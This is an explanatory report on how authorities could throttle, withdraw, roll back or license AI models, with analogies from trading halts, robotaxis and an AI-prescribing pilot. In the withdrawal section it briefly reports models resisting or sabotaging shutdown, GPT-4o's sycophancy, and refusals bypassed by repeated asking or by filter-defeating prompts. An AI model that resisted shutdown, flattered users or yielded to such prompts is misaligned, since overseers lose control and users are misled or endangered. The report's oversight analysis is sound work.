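In the scenario where a company restores its old hourly limit for all but approved customers, its model is being used both for a political campaign against a small country and by a global network of agents stealing trade secrets about US computer chips. Nobody knows who is directing the network. The company learns of the political campaign from investigative journalists, and its security team already has a plan for dangerous uses of the model. The approved customers, which include energy companies and emergency services, use the model only for narrow purposes. The company contacts other safety-critical customers individually to discuss switching to different systems. It lifts the limit after several months, once it has identified the culprits and tightened its tracking.

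Before ordering the same measure, a regulator would want the company's hourly request counts from before and after it raised the limit, to see whether the harm grew as requests did. It would also want to know how many requests the suspicious accounts make. If a thousand of them each stay below the old limit, restoring it would not slow them. The regulator could use the same counts to check how much the old limit would restrict honest customers, which is very little if nearly all of them stay below it anyway.

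The exemptions are probably the hardest part. Somebody has to draw up the list of exempt customers before the emergency, and their accounts become worth stealing. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, a company considers keeping approved customers connected but decides against it because attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. A regulator could instead give each exempt customer its own ceiling, somewhat above its normal use. The ambulance service would keep working, and a thief who took over its account would gain little.

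As of early December 2026, no public authority is known to have imposed a rate limit on a general-purpose model. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act does have a clause on throttling, and Utah limits a medical AI service by number of patients.

### A legal ceiling on computing power

A far more ambitious proposal would limit the AI system itself, whoever is using it. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that nobody could control a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that governments should stop companies from building one. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

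The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes two caps, which governments could later adjust. The first limits the total computation behind any output of an AI system, including its training, to 10^27 arithmetic operations. The second limits the system to 10^20 operations a second while it runs, which the chapter roughly converts to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 10,000 of the newer B200s. A system that ran at that speed without human input would reach the first cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, even if its training had used no operations.

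The cap on speed limits what many networks could do when joined, whereas the training cap applies to a single network. Aguirre concedes that computation is a very imperfect proxy for what an AI system can do, but it can be counted, and very few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

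Enforcement would rely on the chips. Any cluster capable of more than 10^18 operations a second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. Withholding permission would stop the model. Several governors could share this power so that none could give or refuse permission alone. Aguirre would begin with a US pause on training runs above the cap, followed by an agreement with China and other chip-making countries, and by an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

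What the speed cap would count is not entirely clear. The essay's *Appendixes* define the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. This definition seems to treat a million unrelated conversations separately. But the same appendix suggests approximating the rate with the speed of the whole cluster, which would add the conversations together. A popular chatbot might therefore be illegal only under the approximation.

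Aguirre raises several objections to his own scheme. Better algorithms need less computation, and a study he cites found that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed that trend, a system that needs 10^27 operations today would need about 10^25 in five years, the level at which his scheme only begins to require reporting. Faster chips would also bring smaller clusters under the rules, and eventually perhaps single processors. He expects complaints about surveillance too, and admits that the scheme looks much like nationalising computation, though he thinks this is safer than governments taking over the most powerful AI.

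The caps would do nothing about the fraud gangs, whose calls need only a tiny fraction of 10^20 operations a second.

### Trading halts

Stock markets have the longest record with public limits on the speed of automated systems. Computers place many of the orders. When prices fall too far, US exchanges stop all trading, by both people and programs, under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves. The exchanges adopted these "circuit breakers" in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day the previous October.

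The thresholds soon went out of date. According to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), the first rules halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 points, then equal to 12%. By October 1997 the threshold was 350 points, but the market had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.54%. Trading stopped, resumed, and then stopped for the rest of the day after the index dropped another 200 points. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and set the lowest threshold at 10%. That proved too high in May 2010, when the market fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. Fixed caps on computation would also go out of date, probably sooner.

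Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts apply only between the 9:30 a.m. opening and 3:25 p.m. In March 2020, the pandemic set off the 7% halt four times.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
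| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The working group, made up of exchanges and the industry's own regulator with advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end. The futures exchange CME halted trading about a minute late because it had to act by hand after a conference call, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime. The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than the evidence that they happened on time. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, but they might have done so anyway. The group also compares the later steadiness with January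 2020 in its conclusion, but mostly with the rest of that turbulent spring in its detailed analysis.

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a breaker. Hui Chen told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that a halt traps investors in shares they may need to sell, so some sell early and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell. Data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 fit the model, as prices swung more and trading increased when the market neared the threshold for a halt. But falling markets tend to become more volatile even without a breaker, so the data alone can't show that the breaker was the cause.

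The working group found no magnet effect. It based this on the index falling 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and falling more than 7% on other days without reaching 13%. This shows that a threshold doesn't always pull prices all the way to it, but some traders may still have sold early. A more direct study by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March halts.

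China's experience was much worse. Its breaker, introduced in January 2016 with a threshold of 5%, halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. Chen advises setting wider thresholds where prices normally swing more, and looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working instead of relying on price alone. In his model, breakers can leave investors better or worse off, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much is sensible sharing of risk.

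South Korea's "sidecar" specifically targets automated trading by suspending program trading, in which computers place the orders, for five minutes. The sell-side sidecar takes effect when a leading futures index has been down at least 5% for a minute. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exchange had used sidecars 43 times on its main market that year by 30 July, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. Prices often kept falling until they triggered the full circuit breaker. *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (Financial News, 2026) counted seven full halts by mid-July, more than half of all those since 2000, and reported that brokers partly blamed funds that use borrowing to magnify price movements. The sidecar may still have slowed some of these falls, but five minutes without program trading evidently did not remove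 the reasons to sell. The exchange used it again on 23 November, for the second trading day in a row (*Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, The Korea Times, 2026).

An AI regulator has no public number, like a share index, that everyone accepts as the trigger for a limit. It would have to choose one, perhaps fraud reports per day, and users could then see a limit coming. A gang that expected a limit on Friday could spend the week generating phishing emails to send later, though it could not stockpile live phone calls.

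## Can a model be withdrawn or rolled back once it is in use?

A provider can cut off all access to a hosted model, in principle within hours, because the provider and its partners hold every copy. This is usually called a withdrawal, although EU law would call it a recall when existing customers also lose access. Withdrawing a model can itself cause harm if customers have built their work around it. Once anyone can download the weights, nobody can fully withdraw the model.

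### Shutting down a hosted model

Suppose a regulator orders a provider to completely withdraw a model that the fraud gangs are using. The provider would start by refusing new sessions, which is a quick change of settings but doesn't stop work already under way. If 36,000 agents are running at that point, each for two hours and started at a steady rate, 18,000 will still be running an hour later.

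The next step is to restrict access keys. One key usually opens several of a provider's models, so cancelling every key would also cut the ambulance service off from the older model it needs as a substitute. It is better to cancel the gangs' keys and, for everyone else, remove only the permission to use the dangerous model. The provider also has to cancel jobs that customers have queued and block any versions they have retrained, because those are separate sets of weights, often with their own names.

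Withdrawing a model is awkward when agents are in the middle of a task. If the model stops answering after an agent has paid 400 of a company's 900 staff, 500 people go unpaid, and a replacement that starts from the top of the list pays 400 people twice. Letting every agent finish would avoid this, but the gangs' agents would go on calling pensioners for up to two hours. A reasonable compromise is to let each agent complete its current action, record what it has done and then stop. The customer's own software usually carries out the actions, so it has to keep the record. The software around the model should also stop the agent, because in experiments some models have resisted or sabotaged attempts to shut them down.

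The provider can't shut down every copy itself. Amazon, for example, would have to take down the copy of Claude that it runs on Bedrock. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers to record which companies can use the model, which of them hold the full weights and where each copy runs. Without such a record, a provider trying to obey a withdrawal order could miss a copy and leave it running.

Customers then need something to use instead. O'Brien and colleagues would first contact customers in safety-critical work, such as the makers of mental health apps, while individual subscribers might get only an email and a public announcement. A provider can also route requests to another model automatically. Claude Fable 5, for example, came back from its 2026 suspension with a fallback model. But the substitute may have the same weakness. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, people use a leaked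 model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a rival company's hosted model, which then gives them a process for developing airborne rabies. The rival removes its model, and the industry holds emergency meetings about whether to remove or roll back other models that the same prompts might defeat.

The provider should keep the weights and the logs. Investigators need both to reproduce the fault, and a suspended model cannot return without its weights. Police trying to identify the gangs may ask to delay the shutdown by a few hours, just as security teams sometimes leave an intruder connected for a while to find out who it is. More pensioners would lose money during the delay.

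Finally, someone has to confirm that the model is no longer in use. A regulator can send test requests from ordinary accounts in several countries and through each cloud company. If all of them fail, the public routes are closed. An inspector would need access to the servers to check whether the provider's own staff are still using the model, or whether the same weights are still running under a different name.

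### What a rollback requires

A rollback disrupts customers less than a withdrawal because they still have a working service. It is easy only if the provider has kept the old version, that version is still safe, and customers' software still works with it.

Keeping an old model's weights costs little. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Running an old model for millions of people is harder. If it needs twice as much computing per answer as its successor, the same chips can serve only half as many requests, so the provider has to impose a rate limit along with the rollback.

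The old version may also have the same fault, unnoticed. In O'Brien and colleagues' case of the model that hijacked other users' requests, the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same. Even a version that was safe when it was retired may lack defences against attacks discovered since.

Whether customers' software still works after a rollback depends on what they have changed since the update. Suppose the maker of the physiotherapist's app has started sending each patient's whole history with every question, because the new version can read that much text at once. After a rollback, the app might fail or, worse, ignore half the history without warning. Developers who use a model through an interface can often stay on a dated version until they decide to switch, so different customers may be using different versions. An order to roll back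 "the model" would then be ambiguous, and the authority would have to name the versions it means.

A rollback also does not reverse anything the newer version did while it was running, such as sending emails or writing code that remains in customers' products.

### OpenAI's rollback of April 2025

The best-documented rollback is OpenAI's. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began to introduce an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed:

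| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 25–27 April | Watched early use and read users' feedback; by Sunday the 27th it was clear that something was wrong |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly |
| 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version |
| 29 April | Finished, about 24 hours later |

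OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight and paying users later on the 29th, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI says it trains a model by scoring its answers to questions with several "reward signals" and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

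OpenAI's tests before launch missed the update's sycophancy because none of them measured it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

Conditions for the rollback were nearly ideal. The old version had been out of use for only a few days, and customers had not had time to build anything that required the new one. The episode still lasted five days, and OpenAI took more than half of that time to notice the problem. A regulator would probably have been slower, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so outsiders had little reason to look for a new version.

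The restored version was not clearly safe either. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no launch test for it until after the rollback. The company restored a model that had never passed such a test, on the evidence that users had complained about it less. That evidence was good enough for an emergency, but it would be a weak basis for a public order certifying that the danger had passed.

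### Customers who depend on the model

Users resisted when OpenAI later tried to retire GPT-4o. In August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on the same day. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice and despite renewed protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

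These users could switch at once to a newer model in the same app, and most faced no practical loss, but a hospital might. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft 600 discharge letters a day, and a doctor needs two minutes to check a draft but twelve to write a letter from scratch. Without the model, the letters would take 100 more hours of doctors' time every day, the work of about 13 extra people. A bank that screens payments with a model would face a harder choice, between letting payments through unchecked and delaying them. A software company that uses AI to write most of its code could keep working, but slowly, and its staff might no longer know parts of the code well.

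O'Brien and colleagues predicted in 2023 that this dependence would grow, and that customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators would press companies not to restrict a model that needed restricting. They therefore recommend contracts that settle refunds and name each customer's fallback, whether an older model, conventional software or human staff. A contract that promises the service will be available 99.9% of the time should exempt emergencies, because otherwise the provider has a financial reason to restore a dangerous model early. For a few uses, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues doubt that any fallback is good enough and suggest relying less on AI to begin with.

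Some customers already have to plan for a withdrawal. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have exit plans for the technology suppliers behind their critical functions. Hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their record systems fail. For a business with no such habits, a sensible minimum is to keep a second model from a different company ready and test it regularly on real tasks. A second model from the same company protects less, since an order might cover both. Even a rival's model may not be enough if many customers switch to it at once and the rival has to throttle everyone.

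An open-weight model avoids these problems because no provider can change or retire a copy that the customer holds. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this among the benefits of open weights. The more often authorities withdraw hosted models, the more reason careful businesses have to move to models that nobody can withdraw.

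### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models they built from improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a fraudster hand over profits.

| Company | The FTC's complaint | What the company had to delete | What deletion did not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
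| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo storage app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data made without consent, and the models and algorithms developed with users' photos | The company had already sold face recognition to businesses, and it paid no fine |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Their weight-loss app collected data from children as young as eight without parents' permission | The data and any models or algorithms built with it | Children had already used the app; the $1.5 million penalty went to the government, not to them |
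| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face recognition wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters | The images and the models developed from them, including those held by other firms | Staff had already confronted innocent people and had searched an 11-year-old girl |

Rite Aid had stopped using its system in 2020, three years before the order, so the order's five-year ban on face recognition probably mattered more than the deletion. In all three cases, deletion took away something the company should not have had. It did not compensate anyone, and the staff still knew how to build another model from better data.

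These were fairly narrow systems. A general-purpose model learns from a vast amount of text, and nobody can reliably remove one person's data from the finished weights. An order to delete the whole model because a small part of its data was unlawful would take it away from every customer, including the hospital. It would also not affect other models that people had trained on its answers.

Deletion is hard to verify because no inspection can prove that nobody kept a copy. The Everalbum order relied on a sworn statement from the company. Deletion is also the only measure against a hosted model that a successful appeal cannot reverse. If a court overturns a suspension, the provider can restart the service the same day. An authority that wants a model destroyed could therefore have the weights locked away first and deleted only after the appeals are over.

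### When the weights are public

The last good opportunity to withdraw an open-weight model comes before the developer publishes its weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found the model significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest leading models. If the testers had found the opposite, a government would have had at most eleven days to act, and in practice only China's could have compelled the company to withhold the weights.

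Users can remove the safeguards after release, but often they have little need to. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused to help with AISI's hacking tests, and that the testers overcame these refusals by asking a few more times.

An authority can still act against hosting sites, cloud companies and commercial users. Taking down the download stops casual users. Cloud companies told not to run the model would need a way to recognise it, and a customer can hide it by slightly altering the weights or encrypting them. A ban on business use would probably work well against hospitals and banks, which answer to auditors and insurers, but the danger comes from the fraud gangs, which would ignore the ban and run the model on their own chips.

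The chips needed to run these models aren't much of an obstacle for long either. An August 2025 analysis listed on *Open-weight models*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, found that models that fit on consumer graphics cards trail the best AI by a year or less. Cloud companies can therefore control access to a given level of ability for only about a year. Running costs are also low. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, though neither got further into the network than the best closed models.

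### How much time a withdrawal buys

Withdrawing a hosted model keeps its abilities from the public only until an open-weight model catches up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay by taking each major open-weight model's score on an index that combines several tests and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Other leading open-weight models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind when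 they were released.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models in October 2026 and put the lag at six to seven months. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag may have changed again since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi did about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks. This suggests a lag of about five months, though neither model completed the hardest network.

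If open models stay about as far behind as they are now, a withdrawal buys roughly

time bought = L − a

where L is the lag and a is the model's age on the day of withdrawal. With Raschka's 93 days, withdrawing a model three days after its release buys 90 days, while waiting two months leaves about 33. With a lag of 200 days, in the middle of Epoch's range for hacking, the same two-month wait leaves 140. A slow regulator may therefore achieve almost nothing against a general ability and still gain several months against a cyber threat.

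The formula is only a rough guide. An open model with the same average score may lack the ability that worried the authority, or may have acquired it earlier. Developers of open models also learn from the answers of closed ones, so withdrawing a closed model might lengthen the lag a little. Raschka points out that companies may reach a score privately before they release anything, but this matters less for withdrawals, which concern models that the public could already use.

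Whether a few months are worth the disruption depends on what people do with them. Software companies could use the time to find and fix flaws, which would help if the fixes reached users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

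### Chip licences that expire

To deal with copies that nobody can find, some researchers propose making individual chips depend on regular permission, much as Aguirre proposes for large clusters. A chip would stop when its licence from a regulator ran out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of computing. Expiry is essential because a regulator can withhold the next licence but, as Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

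An earlier paper by the same author, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), sets out the procedure. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is meant for it, and accepts only a serial number higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the cycles as it works and halts at zero until it gets another licence.

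The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip that runs at 2 × 10^9 cycles a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would use it up in

10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds,

or just under six days. That is also the longest such a chip could keep running at full speed after the regulator stopped issuing licences, unless the owner had saved some. An owner with 30 unused licences could continue for about 174 days, most of the time that a withdrawal would buy against a cyber threat. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

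The 2024 design needs only new firmware, the basic software built into a chip, so a maker could in principle add it to chips already sold, but someone with the right equipment could tamper with the hardware. The 2025 design puts thousands of small security circuits inside each new chip. Each circuit generates a random number and accepts only a licence made for that number, so an old licence is useless. Without a licence, the circuit blocks some simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition. An attacker would have to disable thousands of these circuits without damaging the chip around them. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

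The scheme still depends on the regulator's secret key. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. A network failure could also stop honest owners from using their chips. Longer-lasting licences reduce that risk but give smugglers more time.

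Making the security features themselves trustworthy may be harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that most high-performance chips appear to be designed without important security practices, such as having leading outside experts try to break in. If someone found a flaw in the licensing circuits after the chips were sold, fixing it might require replacing millions of expensive chips.

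In 2024 Petrie thought that a firmware version could be ready within a year, and a more secure hardware version two to four years after that work began. That now looks optimistic. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware restrictions on what chips may run the same low readiness rating as chip location checks. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues call for licences as part of a worldwide "pause button" for training AI, but concede that not all measures requiring hardware changes are ready for use. As of early December 2026, no government is known to require expiring licences.

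Even a perfect licence could not withdraw one model without stopping everything else on the chip, because Petrie's designs switch the whole chip on or off. If a regulator refused a licence to a data centre because one customer was running a banned open-weight model, it would also stop the software of a hospital that shared the chips. The millions of AI chips already in use have no such circuits, so their owners could keep running the banned model until the hardware wore out.

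## What has been learned where authorities already restrict machines by place, number or permit?

Public authorities have more experience restricting cars, drones and satellite signals than restricting AI models. California decides which roads a driverless car may use, and Utah bases what an AI prescriber may do on the number of patients it has treated. The US government degraded civilian GPS for about ten years. Some of these controls worked well, and others failed for reasons that would also apply to a chatbot.

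### How California confines a robotaxi

A company needs approval from two state agencies before it can charge for driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars can drive safely, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies may test cars with a safety driver, and six have received a permit to test without one. Only Waymo has a permit to deploy driverless cars for the public.

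A permit can set the area, the hours, the speed and the number of cars. In June 2022 the CPUC let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), charge fares in up to 30 cars on some San Francisco streets, at no more than 30 miles an hour and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

Regulators widen the limits as a company gains experience. Automotive Fleet reported that Waymo's first driverless tests in California covered parts of five towns around Mountain View. In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged Waymo's territory, adding San Diego, Sacramento and other places. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve a passenger safety plan for the larger area, and the CPUC (2026) did so on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision. Either agency can narrow the permission much faster.

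A robotaxi has to know where it is to drive, and a passenger can't disguise the car's position. California now relies on this in emergencies. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, police and fire officials can tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars away, and it risks losing its permit if they stay.

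### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, according to Coverager's *California DMV suspends Cruise’s testing permits*. The car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The agency learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the full video over an unreliable connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

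On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. The suspension took effect immediately and had no set end (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that the DMV cited both the danger and the missing information. The order came 22 days after the crash, and for the first half of that time the DMV lacked the most important evidence.

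Cruise's fleet was already limited in size. In August, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night. Halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of crashes, but every car still on the road ran the same software as the one that dragged the woman.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars throughout the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing cost and growing competition. The suspension was therefore probably not the only cause, but the case shows that a "temporary" measure can have severe effects on a company with one product.

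### Waymo's software fixes

Waymo obeyed its restrictions promptly, but its repairs were less dependable.

| Problem | Repair or restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing | Software update, fully deployed by 17 November 2025 | Most of the reported incidents happened after the update |
| Cars entered freeway lanes closed for construction | State restrictions after incidents on 18 May 2026, and a recall in June | Three cars entered another closure on 5 November |
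| A car moved wrongly at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic | Update completed on 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The school bus figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* records that the agency opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the update had worked. The count shows that the problem continued after the update, but it doesn't alone prove that the update was useless, because by then Waymo was driving more and people were looking out for violations.

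The DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California six days after the construction incident on 5 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV's spokesman said that repeated entries into active work zones made the cars an "imminent hazard". To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has fixed the problem. The public learned of the order only on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

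The DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless service altogether, but this order let Waymo's cars keep driving on city streets. It also led Waymo to stop using freeways everywhere, not only in California, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Waymo then filed two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In American car law, a recall requires a company to repair a defect, which it can often do with a software update. This is much weaker than a recall under the EU's AI Act. The cars kept running while Waymo was still working on its repair for the freeway problem (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

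Waymo points out that nobody was hurt in the freeway closures and says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. If that holds on freeways, the ban may have moved some passengers into more dangerous cars. The DMV would need freeway crash rates for both Waymo's cars and human drivers to know, and a count of construction zone incidents doesn't provide them. Still, three cars driving towards road workers is a good reason to act before those rates are known.

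### When the cars stopped by themselves

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A commentary published a hundred days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud, which triggered the cars' built-in safety response of stopping in place. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and several other vehicles rear-ended the ones in front.

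Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. The national government then stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that this prevented every company from adding cars, starting new tests or entering new cities, while existing services elsewhere continued. Regulators had also frozen approvals in late 2024, to calm Wuhan residents who feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. A permit system lets an authority halt expansion for safety or for other reasons.

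Licensing resumed in July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler traffic, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). By early September Baidu had not published the cause or described its repairs. The restriction kept the cars off the roads for four months, but outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified their return.

The outage also shows the risk of controls that stop a machine when it loses contact with a server, as expiring chip licences would. A car can safely stop in a car park, but not on an elevated road. A draft of China's new national safety standard, which takes effect next July, requires a car to handle a lost connection by itself.

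### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026 Utah began to let an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions to patients who have not seen a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

| Patients | What a doctor does |
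|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| 501 onwards | Checks a sample each week |

The doctor can prevent a mistake during the first stage, but after that can only find it once it has been made. Acne creams rarely do serious harm, so a delay of a few days in finding a mistake is tolerable, but it might not be for heart drugs.

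How much can 100 patients prove? Suppose that a proportion p of prescriptions contain a serious error, independently of each other. The chance that n prescriptions contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives approximately

p = 3/n

as the highest error rate that an unblemished record leaves reasonably likely. After 100 patients without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 500 it could be 0.6%, or one in 170. A fault that affects one patient in a thousand has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500 at all. The numbers are therefore large enough to catch a poor prescriber but too small to find a rare reaction.

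The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If Nolla replaced the underlying model after patient 500, the record would cover only the old version, and it would be sensible to start again with full approval.

Permission should narrow when the weekly checks go badly, but a small sample can be slow to reveal a problem. If 2% of prescriptions were wrong and doctors reviewed 20 a week, they would find at least one mistake in only a third of weeks. A good rule would combine several weeks' results, set the error rate at which prior approval resumes, and restore prior approval immediately after any serious injury. The published stages depend on the number of patients, which measures the system's experience but not its performance.

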